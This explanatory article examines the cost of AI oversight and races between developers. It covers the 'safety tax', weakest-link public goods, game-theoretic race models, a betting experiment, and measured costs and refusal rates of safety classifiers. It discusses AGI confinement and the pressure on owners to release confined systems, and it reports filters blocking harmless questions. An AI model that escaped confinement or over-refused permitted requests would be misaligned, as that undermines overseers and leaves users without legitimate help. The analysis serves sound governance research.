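# The competitive cost of AI oversight and the weakest-link problem in global control

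## What oversight costs and what a weakest link is

AI oversight means checking, approving, delaying or stopping what an AI system or its developer does. An oversight mechanism is any single arrangement for doing this, whether carried out by people or by other programs. Examples include a clerk who must confirm each payment before an AI agent sends it, a program that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers, and a company rule that a new model must go through three months of tests before it goes on sale.

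Oversight takes resources, which a developer can save by skipping it. Two claims about AI safety start from this fact. The first is that a company or country that adopts oversight falls behind one that does not, and so comes under pressure to drop it. The second is that if a single uncontrolled system could do harm worldwide, the least careful developer endangers everyone, however careful the others are. People tend to combine the claims, often with the United States and China in mind, but either can be true without the other. Oversight might take almost no resources, and one reckless company might still neglect it. Or it might take a great deal, while a company that skips it endangers only its own customers.

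### The safety tax

Oversight slows a company down, uses computing power, makes its models less useful and drives away customers. The company earns nothing from a model under review, and its engineers may have to wait for the result before they build on it. Checks done by software take computing power. If a company has its model write two answers to every request, so that a second program can pick the safer one, it doubles the cost of writing answers. If the model writes four answers to the riskiest tenth of requests and one to the rest, the cost rises by 30 percent (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3).

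*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a speed limit on self-driving cars as an example of lost usefulness, since it makes the ride safer and slower. It also mentions a company that loses a sale by refusing to build a facial recognition system because it might undermine civil liberties. Delay, computing power and lost usefulness would burden a developer even if it had no rivals, but customers can leave only if someone else has a product to sell them.

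Researchers call the total cost of a safety measure, compared with going without it, the safety tax or alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry points out that the word "tax" is slightly misleading, since the cost includes developers' time, extra computing and worse performance as well as money. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to bear the tax, through persuasion or agreements among them, and reducing it by finding less burdensome methods.

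*Safety tax functions*, a post on the same forum, lets the tax vary with how capable the technology is. This covers both a problem that requires a lot of resources until someone solves it and none afterwards, and a problem that permanently takes a share of everyone's resources.

A safety measure can pay for itself. Buyers who can judge a product's safety will pay more for a safer one, and the maker of a dangerous one risks lawsuits and a bad reputation. Askell and colleagues doubt that these pressures are strong enough in AI. Most buyers cannot inspect a complex model, just as airline passengers cannot inspect the software that flies the plane. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian in front of a car with bad brakes. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues likewise write in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company bears the cost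 of its safety measures itself but cannot capture all of the benefit.

### The lead

How much a delay hurts the leading developer depends on its lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. If the delay is shorter than the lead, the developer can still stay first. For example, a leader that is nine months ahead and spends three months on tests still releases its model six months before the rival can match it.

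Repeated delays add up. If the leader halts development for three months with every new generation of models and the rival never halts, a nine-month lead is gone after three generations. More generally, if the leader starts *L* months ahead and halts for *d* months per generation, while the rival halts for *r* months, the lead after *n* generations is *L* − *n*(*d* − *r*) months. Only the difference between the halts matters, so a rule that slows both developers equally does not change the lead.

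This arithmetic probably overstates how much many kinds of oversight slow a developer, because it assumes that development stops during tests. A company can often withhold a finished model from customers while its researchers work on the next one, so the delays do not add up. A late release may also slow a rival that learns by copying released products. But a developer in second place has no lead to give up, and any halt in its own development puts it further behind.

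First place may also be worth less than developers think. Askell and colleagues note that the first company in a market can gain patents, customers who find switching inconvenient, and early claims on scarce hardware, data and researchers. But they also cite work finding that latecomers often do better, because they can use the front-runner's research and know more about the market and the rules. They therefore describe their own analysis as covering pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also draw on an economic finding that in research races with no finish line, the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead over second place grows. If that holds for AI, the pressure on oversight is greatest when developers are closely matched.

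### Where the argument came from

The worry predates the current AI industry. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide variety of tasks. Some proposals would confine such a system by cutting it off from the outside world or letting it only answer questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that owners would be tempted to let the system out, because it would serve them better if it could act freely. Universal confinement is therefore unlikely.

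Sotala and Yampolskiy drew their evidence from much simpler machines. Trading programs made decisions within fractions of a second, which left no time for a person to approve each trade. Some missile defence systems gave their operators a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They expected autonomous systems to take over any broad field with high stakes, active opponents and a need for speed.

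The survey also contains the claim about the least careful actor. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that a single nation's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe. They also reported the economist James Miller's argument that having more developers leads to more risk-taking, because each one reasons that if it doesn't take the risk, somebody else will. Among other things, they suggested reducing what was later called the safety tax with ready-made confinement software, cheap and easy enough that even a project with little interest in security would install it. They worried that it would also make research teams feel safer than they were.

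The tradeoff is harsher in war. A government that expects almost certain defeat without automated weapons may accept a one-in-ten chance of losing control of them, even though its enemy is making the same calculation and people everywhere share the danger. Companies were talking openly of a race by February 2023, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced at the launch of the company's AI search engine that a race had begun that day.

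### Types of global public good

The idea of a weakest link comes from the economics of public goods. A public good is something people can enjoy without using it up or paying for it, such as clean air, so everyone is tempted to let others pay. Governments deal with this at home through taxes and laws, but there is no world government to do the same for a good that all countries share.

Economists had generally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what people put in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered other rules. Write *x*ᵢ for what person *i* contributes and *X* for the amount that everyone ends up with:

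- Summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Dikes around a low island follow the weakest-link rule, because the sea comes in at the lowest one. A search for a vaccine is closer to the best-shot rule, since one success is enough.

Hirshleifer's result is more optimistic than the phrase "weakest link" now suggests in AI debates. He showed that people undersupply weakest-link goods *less* badly than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods worse. An islander who neglects his stretch of dike floods his own fields along with everyone else's, so he cannot rely on his neighbours' work. With a best-shot good, one good effort is enough, so everybody can wait for somebody else to make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction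 on people who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly supported it.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, applied these rules to countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He illustrated two of them with polio. The vaccines were a best-shot good because researchers developed them in the United States, with an American charity's money and for American use, and the whole world benefited. Eradication is a weakest-link good because one country that fails to eliminate the virus can foil the effort. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett uses five types. He renames best shot "single best effort" and summation "aggregate effort", and adds mutual restraint, which requires countries to refrain from something, and coordination, which requires them to do the same thing.

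AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied the five types to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It classed the technical work of making such a system safe as a single best effort, and thought some country would probably find this work, taken in isolation, worth doing alone. Mutual restraint applied to the conduct of states, none of which should seize the benefits of superintelligence for itself or race to build it first. The article deliberately considered a world in which governments lead development, though it noted that companies led it at the time. It offered a hopeful precedent in the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 even when a nuclear power fought a country without them.

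Blomquist and colleagues added the weakest-link case in 2025, arguing that unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) mentions common AI platforms as an example of coordination, in which each developer's interests mostly match the group's.

| Type | What supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Is enforcement hard? | Counterpart in AI |
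|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally | AI Impacts: technical safety research |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless countries need only coordinate | Blomquist and colleagues: basic safeguards and monitoring wherever AI development or use occurs |
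| Aggregate effort | The total effort | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes | Blomquist and colleagues: jointly developed standards for assessing safety |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests | Yes | AI Impacts: no race and no seizure of the benefits |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for time and for oil tankers | No, once enough countries take part | de Neufville: common AI platforms |

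Like polio, AI safety therefore belongs to more than one row. One laboratory could discover a cheap way to keep powerful systems under control, and everyone could then use it. But it would protect people only to the extent that developers used it, including those who didn't want to.

Weakest-link problems and mutual-restraint problems are easy to confuse because a single actor can cause failure in both. A country without an AI industry contributes its share of restraint by doing nothing, but it can still be a weak link if developers move there to escape stricter rules, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with looser rules.

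### The minimum effort game

Game theorists study weakest-link goods with the minimum effort game. Each player chooses how much effort to make, pays for all of it, and earns a reward that depends on the smallest effort anyone made. Say that five developers each choose a level of care from 0 to 10. Care costs 1 per unit, and each developer gains 2 for every unit of the group's minimum:

payoff = 2 × (lowest care in the group) − (own care)

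If all five developers choose 10, each earns 20 − 10 = 10. A developer that drops to 9 lowers the minimum to 9 and earns 18 − 9 = 9, so it has no reason to drop. If all five choose 3, each earns 6 − 3 = 3. A developer that rises to 4 leaves the minimum at 3 and earns only 6 − 4 = 2, so it has no reason to move either. The same holds at every level from 0 to 10. Each level is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice, and some of these equilibria are much better than others.

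Which outcome the group reaches depends on what the players expect of one another. Suppose a developer is choosing between 10 (full care) and 0 (no care), and thinks each of the other four will independently choose 10 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise. Choosing 10 earns it 20*q*⁴ − 10 on average and choosing 0 earns it nothing, so 10 is the better choice only if *q* is above 84 percent. With nineteen others, *q* would have to be above 96 percent, so a level of trust that is ample for two developers may be far too low for twenty.

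Companies also do not know each other's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied a weakest-link good under that condition. They found several equilibria even when the players start out alike, and the best equilibrium is still inefficient.

A player who cares less about the result makes things worse, though fixing the problem sometimes costs little. Suppose the fifth developer gains only 0.8 per unit of the minimum. It would lose 2 by taking full care, so it takes none, and the other four are then better off taking none too. Together those four give up 40. They could pay the fifth developer slightly more than 2 to cooperate and keep almost all of the 40. Barrett describes similar payments in the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which compensated developing countries for the added cost of complying and restricted trade with countries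 that stayed out.

In the original game, where all five developers gain 2 per unit of the minimum, nobody gains by being careless while the others are careful, but competition can change that. Suppose a developer that drops to 0 while the rest stay at 10 reaches the market first, and that this is worth 12 to it. It now earns 12 instead of 10, and the other four lose 10 each. They do better to drop to 0 too, and once everyone has done so, nobody is ahead and everybody earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none did. Full care is no longer an equilibrium, however much the developers trust each other. Askell and colleagues count a low advantage from cheating and a low exposure to other people's cheating among the conditions that help companies cooperate. Here the advantage is the extra 2 that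 the careless developer gains, and the exposure is the 10 that each careful developer loses.

Barrett's analysis of smallpox suggests that we can tell the two games apart by asking what the last holdout would want once everyone else had done their part. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, since it could then stop vaccinating, and Barrett concludes that coordination should have been enough. About $98 million of international aid bought benefits of roughly $1.35 billion a year. Even so, the campaign only just succeeded, partly because some poor countries lacked the means to do their share. The last careless AI developer may have much less reason to join in. If it fears causing a catastrophe more than it values the customers it could win, the problem resembles smallpox, but otherwise agreements need enforcement.

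### Five developers

The minimum rule also exaggerates how far one actor decides the outcome. Suppose that four careful developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe that reaches everyone, that a fifth has a 10 percent chance, and that all the chances are independent. The world gets through the year only if all five avoid disaster, so the total risk is

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 = 13.5 percent.

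| Change | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| The four careful developers halve their risk | 11.8% |
| The fifth developer halves its risk | 8.7% |
| The four careful developers remove their risk entirely | 10.0% |
| The fifth developer removes its risk entirely | 3.9% |

The fifth developer matters most, because halving its risk would reduce the total danger more than eliminating the risk from the other four. Those four still account for a noticeable part of the danger. If there were eleven developers at 1 percent instead of four, their combined risk would be 10.5 percent, more than the careless developer's alone.

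Removing a percentage point of risk lowers the total by about the same amount whichever developer does it. Cutting the fifth developer's risk from 10 percent to 9 lowers the total by 0.96 points, and cutting one of the careful developers' risk from 1 percent to 0 lowers it by 0.87. The fifth developer matters most mainly because it has much more risk to remove. It probably also has the cheapest precautions left to take, though that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

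"Only as strong as the weakest" is therefore a limiting case. It is nearly right when everyone else's risk is close to zero, and exactly right when the failures overlap completely, so that any flaw that would cause disaster at a careful developer would also cause it at the careless one. With complete overlap, the total risk is 10 percent, and halving the risk of the four careful developers doesn't change it. Developers that train their systems in similar ways probably share some flaws, which would put the true figure between 10 and 13.5 percent.

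The example also treats each developer's risk as fixed, but the competitive cost of oversight could change it. When the careful four halve their risk, the total risk falls by 1.8 percentage points. If they slow down to do it, and the fifth developer wins their customers and pushes ahead with more powerful systems, its own risk may rise. An increase from 10 percent to 12 percent would bring the total to 13.7 percent, slightly higher than before the four took any extra care. Formal models of races address whether rivals would respond this way.

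## Models and an experiment on races between careful and careless developers

When its rivals take more care, a developer may try to pull ahead, or it may slow down too because it is under less pressure. Researchers have modeled this choice since at least 2013. In these models, competition can make developers give up safety for speed. The models differ in their assumptions about how much first place is worth, whose carelessness can cause a disaster and who suffers from it, and these assumptions largely determine how much the least careful developer matters.

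### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

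A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Teams cut corners because the better chance of winning can outweigh the added risk of failure. Suppose two teams, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, don't know their own capability or their rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent. Its AI now fails one time in ten, but its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut its own safety.

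The cutting stops when a further cut would cost as much as it gains. Among *n* equally careful teams, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it, because the AI succeeds with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The cost is ε/*n*, since the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

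*se*/µ = 1/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*en*),

with complete safety whenever µ is at least *en*. In the example, the two teams choose a safety level of 0.5. That leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster and a payoff of 0.25 each, half of what they would get if both chose complete safety. Five teams would choose 0.2, for an 80 percent chance of disaster.

Less hostile teams take fewer risks. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and five teams choose a safety level of 0.4. Teams also take fewer risks when the safety tax is lower. If µ is 2, skill matters more and a team gains relatively little by skipping precautions, so two teams choose complete safety even at an enmity of 1.

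More surprisingly, teams that know more about each other take more risks. When all capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the second team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions, and would find this worthwhile. Two random teams differ in capability by a third on average, so the chance of disaster in the example rises from 50 to 67 percent.

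In this model, the winner's safety level determines the risk of disaster, and the winner may not be the least careful team. Suppose a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 races a reckless team with capability 0.3 and no precautions. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.3, so the more careful team wins and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, compared with 100 percent if the reckless team had won. A reckless team does harm only if it wins or comes close enough to make the winner take fewer precautions. If safety were a weakest-link good, the reckless team would determine the outcome even if it lost.

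### When care spreads by itself

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in rounds between two developers. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one (*s* now stands for speed) but loses everything with probability *p*. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers who finish together split it. In a short race, the prize is worth far more than any income along the way.

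Compare two safe developers with two unsafe ones. Each pair splits the prize, and the unsafe pair gets it *s* times as soon, but an unsafe developer keeps its half only with probability 1 − *p*. Per unit of time, being unsafe together is therefore worth *s*(1 − *p*) times as much as being safe together. Universal safety is better for the developers when this product is below 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

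With a speed advantage of 1.5, the risk has to be above one third.

Developers may still not choose what is best for them as a group, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe behaviour spreads by itself only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*),

or 78 percent when *s* is 1.5. The 3 comes from counting half-prizes. An unsafe developer wins two halves against a safe rival and one half against an unsafe rival, three in all. A safe developer wins one half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

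Han and colleagues call the range between the two conditions the dilemma zone. If the risk is 60 percent and the prize is 100, then over the time a safe developer needs to finish, two safe developers get 50 each and two unsafe ones get 1.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 30 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 60 over the same time, and the safe one gets nothing. Each developer gets more by being unsafe whatever the other does, but both would get more if both were safe, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

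At a risk of 70 percent, the same unsafe developer would get only 45, so two safe developers would have no reason to become unsafe. Unsafe behaviour still spreads in a mixed population, because a safe developer loses everything whenever it meets an unsafe one. This part of the dilemma zone, from 67 to 78 percent, is a problem of trust, like the minimum effort game.

In long races, where income along the way outweighs the prize, safe developers prevailed in the simulations even at a risk of 60 percent.

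When *p* is below one third, Han and colleagues conclude that speed is worth the risk and that regulation could do harm. But they count only the developers' own gains and losses. If each disaster also harmed outsiders 99 times as much as it harmed the unsafe developer, universal safety would be better for society once *p* exceeded a hundredth of the original threshold, or about 0.3 percent. The level at which care spreads by itself would stay at 78 percent, because no developer bears the outsiders' losses. If the harm to outsiders is large enough, almost the whole range below 78 percent becomes a dilemma.

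### How rivals respond to restraint

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, each firm puts a larger share into speed when there are more firms, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, yet they keep racing. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 20, and otherwise brings the winner 10 and the others nothing. Winning is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, and letting a rival win is worth −12. A firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather win. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to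 favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

By the same logic, if a firm credibly promises to invest more in safety and move more slowly, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. At the end of the five-developer example, by contrast, the careless developer pushed ahead as the others slowed. The promise has to be credible because a firm that could quietly break it would be tempted to.

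More resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but they also let a firm spend more on safety. Extra resources can lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, but raise it when the number of firms is above the critical number. Rationing computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with only a few developers.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan estimated how far rivals would follow. The model covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each spend half of their computing power on making their AI more capable. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys them all. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting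 group, while the share of computing power is Gan's assumption.

If one company almost stops its research, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. A common rule that held all three to the same low level would cut the risk to 6 percent, so one company's restraint achieves about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would.

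Even in Gan's model, when one of three companies slows slightly, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each company would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

Better safety work can also make companies race faster. When Gan raised the share of computing power that each company spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies responded by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk fell only from 75 to 54 percent. With safety spending at 25 percent and a common rule on research, the risk was 4 percent.

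### Why companies race

Gan also separated two motives for racing. One is that a company that gets ahead is more likely to become the commercial leader. The other is that each company ignores the harm its speed does to the other two. Gan removed the motives one at a time and worked out how the companies would behave.

| Motives that remain | Share of computing power spent on research | Risk of catastrophe |
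|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 75% |
| Only ignoring the harm to others | 0.33% | 12% |
| Only the contest for the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction, if it is done first, but only 39 percent if companies already count the harm to others. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the motives multiply each other. A company that bears only a third of the danger cares three times as much, relative to that danger, about anything it gains from speed. When Gan started from a risk of 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest accounted for 69 percent of the reduction if done first, 20 percent if companies already counted the harm to others, and 44 percent on average.

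These percentages describe a scenario, and Gan did not estimate them from the behaviour of real companies. Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to use half of their computing power for research, so the model largely assumes a strong contest. The calculation does show that impatience and ignoring the harm to others would not be enough to make companies race so fast. The common rule is also extreme, since it leaves 0.06 percent of computing power for research and lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. The best rule that delays the end of the period by at most a year lowers the risk only to 47 percent.

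### Hidden capabilities

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety measures improve at a fixed speed *g* below 1. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of the safety measures, both firms face a risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means developing no faster than safety improves.

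A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If both firms pace, each gives up some of its own growth but is spared some of its rival's, so pacing costs it (1 − *g*)(α − β). If it slows down alone, it gives up its own growth and gets nothing back, at a cost of (1 − *g*)α. Comparing these costs with the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single hazard rate, gives three cases:

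- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. Neither would stick to pacing, even if the other did.
- If it is between the two costs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, each firm does best to pace if its rival will too, and otherwise to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival never stops racing loses only about 1.5 percent of its payoff, but that is enough to make it race. Faster progress on safety reduces what a firm gives up by pacing. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the boundaries to 0.1 and 0.2.

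All this assumes that firms can see each other's capabilities, but a company may use a new model internally for months before anyone outside learns of it. If models stay hidden for a time *L*, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. With *g* = 0.5 and a six-month delay, the lead is three months, and the cheater keeps it even if its rival then races at full speed. Pacing fails at any delay when the hazard is low, can survive any delay when the hazard is high, and in between survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work.

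Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals increases the danger, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it reduces the danger. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level only once, so they can learn how close the race is but can't respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see, so a firm that expects its rival to notice and retaliate has a reason not to cheat.

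Information can do harm even when firms can react. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can stop developing but never restart. If they see each other's decisions immediately, they stop by a definite point. If they learn of these decisions slowly, or if each firm doubts that the other would ever stop, they may race until disaster is certain. But at moderate levels of trust, learning somewhat faster can make matters worse, because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

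### An experiment with paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. The participants were not AI developers. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent were from South Africa.

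Each participant ran a company and raced against one other person. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that had gone farthest won 100 points, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they tied.

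The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback. After each round, both players saw what the other had chosen, how far each had got and how much risk each had built up.

The table shows average payoffs in points for players who never change their choice, and how often participants actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

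| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe would have earned more than eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half of the time. They had some reason to, because a player who chooses Unsafe just once in a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe wins by half a step. That player has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and earns about 99 points on average, instead of 59.

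The data did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no measurable difference. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices in the race. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

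The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants copied their rivals. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Participants who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by a quarter to a third. Only the larger estimate, which adjusts for each participant's first choice, is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and only just (*p* = 0.048, compared with *p* = 0.113 without the adjustment). After choosing Unsafe, participants who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again than those who were behind. This may be because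 habitual risk-takers get ahead by taking risks, which would hide any effect of falling behind.

Nobody in the experiment developed a technology without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition. Unsafe also earned more points in every round, so players had a reason to choose it even without a rival. The setback affected only the player who suffered it, and players could avoid it by losing, whereas losing a race wouldn't protect a developer from a catastrophe that affects everyone. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who chose Safe once and then Unsafe in every later round would stay half a step behind and earn about 17 points without any risk. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, that is more than the 7 points from matching the rival in every round.

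### What winning is worth and who suffers

The danger in these models depends heavily on how much a lead improves a developer's chance of winning. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. The risk falls to 49 percent if the contest is half as sensitive to head starts, and to 12 percent if head starts don't matter. *Information Hazards in AI Races* similarly concludes that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

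Being first can also be a disadvantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models companies deciding when to release an AI product of uncertain safety. If the first company to release gains a large advantage, companies release too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a company can also learn from its rivals' mistakes, and may then prefer to let one of them release first. In that case, a company that delays a release for testing loses little and may even gain. This reasoning probably applies better to flaws that show up in ordinary use than to a catastrophe that nobody survives to learn from.

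The models also differ in whose carelessness counts.

| Model or experiment | Whose risk counts | Who suffers from a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | Every team |
| Han and colleagues | Each unsafe developer's own | That developer |
| Gan | Every company's, added together | Every company |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | The leader's | Both firms |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | The winner's, or each player's own in a tie | The player whose choices caused it |

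None of these models follows the weakest-link rule. Gan's model comes closest to the example of the five developers, because every company adds to the total risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a careless firm adds no danger of its own until it takes the lead.

If developers disagreed about the danger, the least careful one could still decide the outcome, even if its estimate was wrong. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same estimate. In their example with boundaries of 0.5 and 1, if one firm instead put the hazard at 0.9 and the other put it at 0.4, the second would expect to gain by racing even if the first would pace forever. The first would be glad to pace, but it would do better to race too against a rival that never stops racing.

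## Automatic filters, readable reasoning and human approval in everyday AI products

The race models assume a value for the cost of care. Companies have published measurements of this cost for a few safety measures in AI products on sale. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies measured their own products and had reasons to present them well, though some of the numbers are unflattering.

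### Filters on requests and answers

AI companies often run a separate program, called a filter or classifier, alongside their main model. It reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company pays for the extra computing power, and users get no answer when the filter blocks something harmless.

Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its filters added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model, even though it had built them on a smaller model to save computing. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations with its chatbot, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic later acknowledged that the filters had made its models more expensive to use and more frustrating for people with harmless questions.

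The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), works in two stages. A linear probe, which is a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it writes, checks every exchange. A larger classifier then examines only the exchanges the probe flags. The new system needs 3.5 percent as much extra computing as the previous generation. If that generation added 23.7 percent, the new one adds about 0.8 percent (0.035 × 23.7). For every $100 million a company spends on running its models, the cost of filtering would fall from $23.7 million to about $0.8 million.

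Checking requests in two stages saves so much because most requests are harmless and need only a quick check. Suppose a thorough check adds 20 percent to the cost of an answer and a quick one adds 0.2 percent. If the quick check sends 3 percent of requests to the thorough one, the two together add an average of 0.2 + 0.03 × 20 = 0.8 percent.

The new system refuses 0.05 percent of requests in ordinary use, or one in 2,000. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 0.38 points, which Anthropic measured on whole conversations, but the drop is probably real. Of the systems Anthropic compared, the one that used the least computation was also the hardest to break, so the reduction in computation did not come from weaker protection.

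### Sending requests to a weaker model

Filters became cheaper to run, but Anthropic then needed them to cover much more. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as one it had offered only to selected organisations. The company had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, it extended the filters to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers).

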